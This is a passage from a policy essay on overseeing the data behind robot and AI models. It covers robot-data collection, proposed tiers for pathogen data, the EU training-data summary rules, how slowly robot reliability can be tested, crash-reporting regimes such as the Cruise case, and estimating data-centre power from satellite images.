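An makes the boldest claim for robot data, arguing that whoever builds well-run collection facilities will have leverage comparable to that of a chip factory. But China alone has more than 70 training centres, and a new competitor can buy or hire the robots, hall and trained staff it needs, whereas nobody can set up a rival to TSMC that way. An runs Allston Labs, which builds data infrastructure for robotics and would gain if governments treated such facilities as strategic.

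An answers part of this objection by pointing out that a phone cannot record joint torque or force, which a robot may need for delicate work. If most valuable jobs require such data, the expensive rigs will matter more and collection will be easier to monitor. But An's recommendations are mainly about building, and include shared American facilities, common data formats and a record of where each dataset came from.

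### Copies and synthetic data

Data is non-rival: one developer can use it without leaving less for others. A government that takes 10,000 chips from a company reduces what the company can compute, but if it confiscates a hard drive, the company may still have copies of the recordings elsewhere. Copying also makes a mistaken release hard to correct, since nobody can recall copies already downloaded, such as those of *Egocentric-100K*. Sastry and colleagues give an older example of the difficulty of containing information, the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

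Supporters of data controls can reply that a company can keep others from using its data until someone releases it. Generalist has kept its recordings private and has commercial reasons to continue. Controls would therefore have to apply early, when someone plans or records the data, and would do little about data that is already public.

Thakur and Hausenloy (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warn that synthetic data could undermine controls on both data and compute. A model outside the regulated system could generate data that a government had withheld, and another developer could train on it. They suggest that governments might also use synthetic data themselves, for example to train models to resist attacks or to reinforce desired values. This would improve the models of developers who cooperate, but it would not prevent other developers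 from evading the controls.

An answers that synthetic robot data always starts from real recordings, because nobody can simulate friction or sensor noise that they have never measured. This is a good argument that developers will keep needing real data, but it doesn't show that governments can control that data. If a developer can turn a few dozen hours of recordings into hundreds of thousands of simulated movements, an inspector has to find a few dozen hours of recordings instead of a million, which is harder.

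### Restricting a narrow band of pathogen data

The most developed plan for controlling scientific data covers measurements of viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by how much it could help an AI system learn something dangerous.

| Level | What the data could help an AI system learn | Proposed access |
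|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing of special concern, which covers the vast majority of biological data | open |
| 1 | general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed, with a log of who uses the data |
| 2 | how animal viruses reach new hosts or escape detection | people with a verified identity |
| 3 | how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | approval for each use, in a secure environment |
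| 4 | which changes could make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | advance screening, in a secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would bring their software to the data instead of downloading it. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and could refuse to release the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

The rules would apply only to new data, because trying to recall old copies would be hopeless. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules for everyone, including private companies, and scientists could appeal to a separate body. Bloomfield and colleagues want officials to lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a major outbreak. They accept that the system can last only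 if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed the idea of such controls. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that in February 2026 there was still no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers were leaving out virus data on their own initiative.

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, concludes that experts cannot identify in advance which data points to exclude so that a model cannot make a dangerous prediction but can still make related useful ones. For example, data that helps a model predict whether a virus will become more harmful may also help it predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main remaining option is to exclude large amounts of data,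 which the report expects to hinder research.

Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict whole classes of data, so they don't need to identify individual data points. But they assume that a dangerous ability depends on closely related data, and they admit that some models already predict useful properties of viruses from genetic sequences alone. If models can work out the restricted information from open data, the levels will need revising. A shorter version in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), calls for governments to reassess the restrictions regularly for a similar reason.

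Some experimental evidence supports restricting classes of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that leaving out a broad class of data weakened models in that area and largely preserved their other abilities, but the effect did not last if someone trained the models on the missing data. Control over access to data therefore matters more than a developer's decision to leave it out, since anyone can reverse that decision while the data is freely available.

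### Is other sensor data this narrow?

Much of the restricted pathogen data is sensor data, since it comes from DNA sequencers and other laboratory instruments. It is easier to control than video of housework because few people can produce it. Producing it requires a specialised laboratory, expertise and usually a funder, and a government can attach conditions to all of these.

A recording of how a particular submarine sounds, or how a particular aircraft appears on radar, is useful for recognising that machine and little else, and armed forces already keep such recordings secret. Controls might also make sense for detailed recordings of people making chemical weapons, which make up a tiny part of all laboratory data and have few harmless uses.

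Manipulation data has no obvious equivalent. A robot that learns to tighten a screw can use that skill to assemble a bookshelf or a bomb. The flexibility that lets robots learn from video of human hands would also make it hard to withhold one harmful skill. A regulator could ban footage of people assembling weapons, but a capable robot might still build one by combining ordinary skills with written instructions. To prevent that, the regulator would have to restrict footage of ordinary work, which is the broad exclusion that worries the National Academies.

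Driving data is hard to restrict selectively for the same reason. The recordings used to train a robotaxi to follow the road and avoid pedestrians make it safe, but they would also be useful to the developer of an autonomous military vehicle.

### What access controls would cost

Restrictions can block uses that save lives. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the pathogen proposal to early 2020. Scientists shared the virus's first genome on 10 January, and vaccine developers were using early studies of the virus to choose candidates before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Many of those studies might have fallen into the proposal's restricted levels. The outbreak exception would have helped only if an expert panel had met and recognised the danger within weeks, when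 nobody yet knew how far the virus would spread.

Household robots would face a milder version of this problem. A cautious official might refuse to license footage of knives, medicines or cleaning chemicals, but those are the objects a robot most needs to learn to handle safely. Footage of accidents and near misses would be just as valuable. Restricting such data could make robots more dangerous without making them much less capable.

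Controls on new data also favour companies that already have plenty. Generalist and NVIDIA, for example, hold large private collections. If a licensing law covered only new recordings, a startup would need permission to collect the kind of data these companies already have and could keep using. Their archives would also become more valuable. Established firms can more easily afford lawyers and secure computing, so Bloomfield and colleagues ask Congress to fund a shared secure environment that small laboratories could use for a fee.

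Whoever approves access to data gains power over research and business. Bloomfield and colleagues describe American committees that control access to human genetic data. Some take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at research officials dislike. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power, threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of controlling compute. All three would probably be worse for sensor data, because an inspector who checked a dataset might have to watch footage of people in their homes.

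Sastry and colleagues suggest limits on compute controls that would also suit controls on sensor data. Governments would leave small-scale users alone, restrict an input in advance only when the danger justifies it, and periodically review the list of restricted technology. A sensible threshold would exempt the woman in Shandong, but a developer could then evade the rule more easily by splitting a large collection among thousands of people like her.

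### Visibility, delay and denial

Governments have the best chance of success if they mainly want a better idea of who is building what. They could require large developers to report how many hours of recordings they hold and what kind, and require data companies to report their biggest customers. An auditor could compare the two sets of reports, and a large mismatch would be a reason to investigate. A secret military programme would not file a report, but governments would still learn how quickly the commercial industry was moving. They would not have to decide in advance which recordings are dangerous.

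Restricting data can delay developers when the data is hard to produce or tied to a place. Rules on pathogen data could slow someone who lacks a suitable laboratory, and China's restrictions on driving data delayed and worsened Tesla's product there. A well-funded robot developer would lose much less time. If its supplier had to stop selling, it could hire 2,667 people and record a million hours in three months, assuming six usable hours per person per day. It could also buy from another supplier. 易 reports prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, or roughly $14 million to $43 million for a million hours. A university laboratory could afford neither option, so the delay would mainly affect developers with the least money.

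Cutting off an actor's data works only if the actor cannot quickly replace the supplier. When the US government closed Ukraine's satellite imagery accounts, Ukraine needed new images every day and had no quick replacement. A robot developer that loses access to a data company can keep training on its old recordings while it hires people to make more. Export controls could deny the developer a very good touch sensor, and customer checks could keep it from buying a rare dataset, but neither would stop a country from training robots if it has workers and phones to record them.

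Governments can also influence what developers build by giving data away. Sastry and colleagues call this kind of influence "allocation". Allocating compute is expensive because two laboratories cannot use the same chip at the same time, but they can train on the same recording. If a government paid people $12 per usable hour to record how to lift a frail patient safely, 100,000 hours would cost $1.2 million in wages, and every developer in the world could train on them.

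## What would dependence on sensor data change for oversight?

Governments could learn a lot by requiring developers to report what data they hold, but only if someone can check the reports. Checking is easier for text than for sensor recordings. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models have learned from, and search it for pirated books or the answers to a test. Outsiders can't search Generalist's half a million hours of recordings, so if the company announces that a robot folded boxes in an unfamiliar warehouse, they have to trust that the warehouse wasn't in the training data.

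Some developers voluntarily publish more. Ma and colleagues name ten datasets and give the hours in each, down to 1.4 hours of a humanoid picking up apples. Anyone can download several of the datasets.

### The EU's public summary

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these dates, according to the law firm Cooley.

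A summary completed under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) would reveal little about sensor recordings. Developers report the size of their video data in one of three bands: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million. The 20,854 hours behind *EgoScale* and Generalist's half a million hours would both fall in the middle band. For other kinds of data, such as joint positions or touch, developers give an approximate size in a unit they choose.

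The summary can also be vague about the source of the recordings. A developer that gets a private dataset from a data broker has to name the dataset only if it is already publicly known. For recordings licensed directly from rights holders, the developer only has to confirm that it has licences and tick the type of data. The Commission limited these details to protect trade secrets. A tailor who wore a head camera near Delhi could not use such a summary to find out which models were trained on the footage.

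Many robot developers don't have to publish a summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model that outputs only arm movements fails this test, although the Commission can still treat it as general-purpose if it performs a wide enough range of tasks.

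A company that adapts someone else's model takes on the duty only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, a startup adapting a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train could use up to 10²⁴ operations of its own without having to provide a summary. That is a hundred times the compute needed to train the RoboJEPA models to push objects in simulation, so the startup could probably train on a very large private collection of data.

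Compliance has improved but is still patchy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same Dublin research group, the AI Accountability Lab, now has 80. It also lists 46 models that the group believes need a summary but lack one, including four of Google's Gemini Robotics models and VITRA, a Microsoft robot model trained on videos of people. This assessment is preliminary, and Google may believe that a summary for a related model covers its robot models.

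According to Vedder, GPT-6 Astra learned partly from egocentric video and robot recordings. The AI Accountability Lab gives the public summary of its training data a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab complains that most companies mention datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can tell which pages a model learned from. Adding a date would fix this, because researchers could then look up the pages. They could not look up private sensor recordings, so even a perfect summary of those could be checked only by an auditor with access to the recordings.

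### What robots will have to record

The AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically while they run. This requirement would have covered many robots directly, but the Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of that part of the Act in July 2026. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, a separate safety law, by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation contains some recording duties of its own, and it starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document.

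| Duty | Robot developers it covers | Applies from | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training data | those with general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | anyone |
| Data on safety decisions, kept for one year | makers of machines that learn and act with some autonomy | 20 January 2027 | national authorities, on request |
| Log of interventions and safety software versions, kept for five years | makers of machinery in general | 20 January 2027 | national authorities, on request |
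| Logs and incident reports equivalent to the AI Act's | makers of machinery with high-risk AI | by 2 August 2028 | depends on rules not yet written |
| The AI Act's own logging duty | makers of some other products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2028 | national authorities, on request |

According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the records required from January 2027 cover only decisions by software that performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone steps too close. A separate model that decides how to carry a pan of hot oil might not be covered. The records are also kept "exclusively" to show a national authority that the machine complies with the law, so an injured worker or a university researcher would need another legal way to get them.

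The rules due in 2028 could be broader, because they must reflect the AI Act's duties to monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body that studies workplace risks, warns that the rules' effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### Why testing a robot takes so long

Records from deployed robots are especially important because tests before release reveal little. An evaluator can ask a chatbot ten thousand questions overnight, but each robot test takes as long as the task itself, and someone has to put the objects back before the next one.

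Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts. Its true success rate might be well above or below 90%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the range is roughly 70% to 97%. The robot might fail in as few as 3% of attempts or as many as 30%, a big difference for anyone working beside it.

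Showing that a robot rarely fails takes many attempts. If it fails with probability q each time, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, a tester needs 0.99ⁿ to fall below 0.05, which takes 299 attempts without a failure. If the robot fails once, the tester needs 473 attempts in total. Showing that q is below 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts without a failure. At three minutes each, including the reset, these take about 150 hours for one task, and the tester may have to start again with each new version of the model.

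Robot researchers usually run far fewer attempts. Ma and colleagues ran 80 real-world attempts with each model, at tasks such as dealing cards and picking up eggs. Their own model succeeded 52 times, compared with about 47 for the best rival, OpenWAM. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in OpenWAM's favour to 21 in favour of their model, so OpenWAM could be the better model. They would have needed about 940 attempts with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

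The same team ran 5,200 attempts on one simulated benchmark and 5,000 on another. Their model led by 5.8 points on the first, well beyond the margin of error of about two points. It led by 1.5 points on the second, about the size of the margin, so even 5,000 attempts were not enough to show clearly which model was better.

Simulation makes it practical to run many attempts, but a simulator with the wrong friction value will give a precise but wrong answer. Ma and colleagues used different tasks in simulation and on the real robot, so their results can't show how closely the two agree. A tester can correct for some of the error by running the same attempts in both and measuring the average difference. If the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is ρ, this can reduce the number of real attempts needed by a fraction of up to ρ². A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it by up to a quarter,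 from 940 to about 700. In 2025, Apurva Badithela and colleagues reported reductions of 20% to 25% with a method of this kind.

Showing that self-driving cars cause few deaths would take an impractical amount of test driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they were as safe as American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Machines already in use can build up that much experience much faster, so regulators have a strong reason to collect records from them.

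### Crash reports and recorders

In 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The order covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so companies can't avoid reporting a crash just because the system switched itself off at the last moment. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and a revision in June 2025 gave them five.

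NHTSA publishes the crash reports, so outsiders can count crashes without relying on company announcements. But they can't calculate crash rates from the reports, which don't include the miles each fleet drove. Carmakers whose vehicles transmit data automatically also learn about more crashes, which can make their cars look less safe than those of a company that relies on customers to report them. Companies can also keep details confidential, as Tesla has done with its written descriptions of crashes.

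Most new cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. A US rule from December 2024 extends the recorded period before impact from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the rate from 2 to 10 readings a second. The EU has required recorders in all new cars since July 2024.

A crash in San Francisco showed that regulators can miss important facts when a company holds the recording. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Its cameras recorded this, and Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next day, but the company left it out of its written report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

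California's vehicle regulator said Cruise had initially shown it only the footage up to the first stop, a claim Cruise disputed. The regulator suspended the company's driverless permits after receiving the full video. In 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, in addition to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA. Officials could establish what had happened only once they had the full video. A requirement to submit the original recording with every serious crash report would have exposed the omission immediately.

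The United States has no equivalent reporting system for robots. Employers must tell the workplace safety agency about a death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24, whatever machine was involved. Makers of household products must report dangerous defects to the consumer safety agency. But neither rule requires robots to record anything, so an investigator might have only witnesses' accounts.

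### Sizing data centres from above

Overseers can also use sensors to find the computers that train AI. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, launched in November 2025, combines satellite pictures with building permits and company announcements. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so analysts can roughly estimate its power use from the size of its cooling system. They count the fans on the cooling units and measure the fans' diameter to estimate how much heat the units can remove.

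Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity may be anywhere from about half to about twice its estimate. A site with an estimated one gigawatt of cooling could therefore have between half a gigawatt and two gigawatts, enough for 400,000 to 1.6 million chips at Sastry and colleagues' ratio of 25 megawatts per 20,000 chips. Permits and electricity contracts can narrow the range.

Thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial thermal pictures of xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which had 35 gas turbines. The city's mayor had said only 15 were on, but the pictures showed 33 giving off heat.

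None of these measurements can show what the chips are computing. A data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, and a picture contains no information about the training data. Governments can also block access to the pictures, as they did during the war in the Middle East.

Satellites would miss the training of many robot models because the chips could fit in an ordinary office building. If a modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hundred of them would take about three days to complete the 10²² operations that the RoboJEPA models needed to learn to push objects. They would draw about 125 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes.

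### Watching machines and watching people

Satellite pictures of a data centre expose almost nobody, because a person seen from above fills only a pixel or two. Recordings from robots and cars reveal far more about people. Robotaxi cameras that recorded a pedestrian's injury would also have recorded everyone else on the street. In 2023, Bloomberg found nine search warrants for footage from the robotaxi company Waymo in San Francisco and Maricopa County, Arizona.

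Home robots can record even more private moments. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers hired to label pictures from test versions of the Roomba robot vacuum had posted some of them on social media, including one of a woman on a toilet. The people in the test homes had agreed to be recorded, but their consent didn't keep the pictures private. If such footage had to be kept for a year in case of an accident, hackers, police and employers could try to get a year's worth of it.

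The simplest way to reduce this risk is to keep less data. An event data recorder saves only a few seconds and usually has no camera. Its record is enough to show whether a car braked, but it can miss an event that unfolds slowly or that the machine fails to recognise. A recorder that stopped at the first impact would have missed the dragging in San Francisco.

Governments can also limit how the records are used. In the EU, data from a car's event recorder must be anonymous, and national authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis. The word "exclusively" in the Machinery Regulation has a similar purpose. Such limits protect the people in the records, but they can also deny access to people with a good reason to see them, such as someone injured by a robot. A later government can also remove the limits, which would allow other uses of records that already exist.

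In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner control over the data in its event recorder. Others generally need the owner's consent or a court order to read it, with exceptions for purposes such as safety investigations. But the act doesn't cover video that the car sends to its manufacturer, and the owner's consent doesn't protect the pedestrians the car films. An employer that owns the car may also be the party most interested in using the records to monitor staff.

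Another proposal is to have an independent body hold encrypted recordings and release them only after an accident. The manufacturer couldn't secretly delete a damaging clip, and the police couldn't browse the footage without the body's cooperation. Alternatively, the recordings could stay on the robot, which would send the body a digital fingerprint of each one as it was made. If anyone later changed a recording, it would no longer match its fingerprint. However, a fingerprint can't prove that the camera was on or pointing the right way. A body that held recordings from millions of homes would also be an attractive target for hackers and intelligence services.

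Regulators could avoid building such an archive by sending their software to the manufacturer's data, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for research on viruses. An inspector might ask how often a robot touched a person with more than a certain force, and receive a number instead of a video. This would probably work well for known dangers that a robot's sensors measure directly. It would work less well for unexpected dangers, because an inspector who had never thought of a robotaxi dragging someone after a crash would not know to ask about it.
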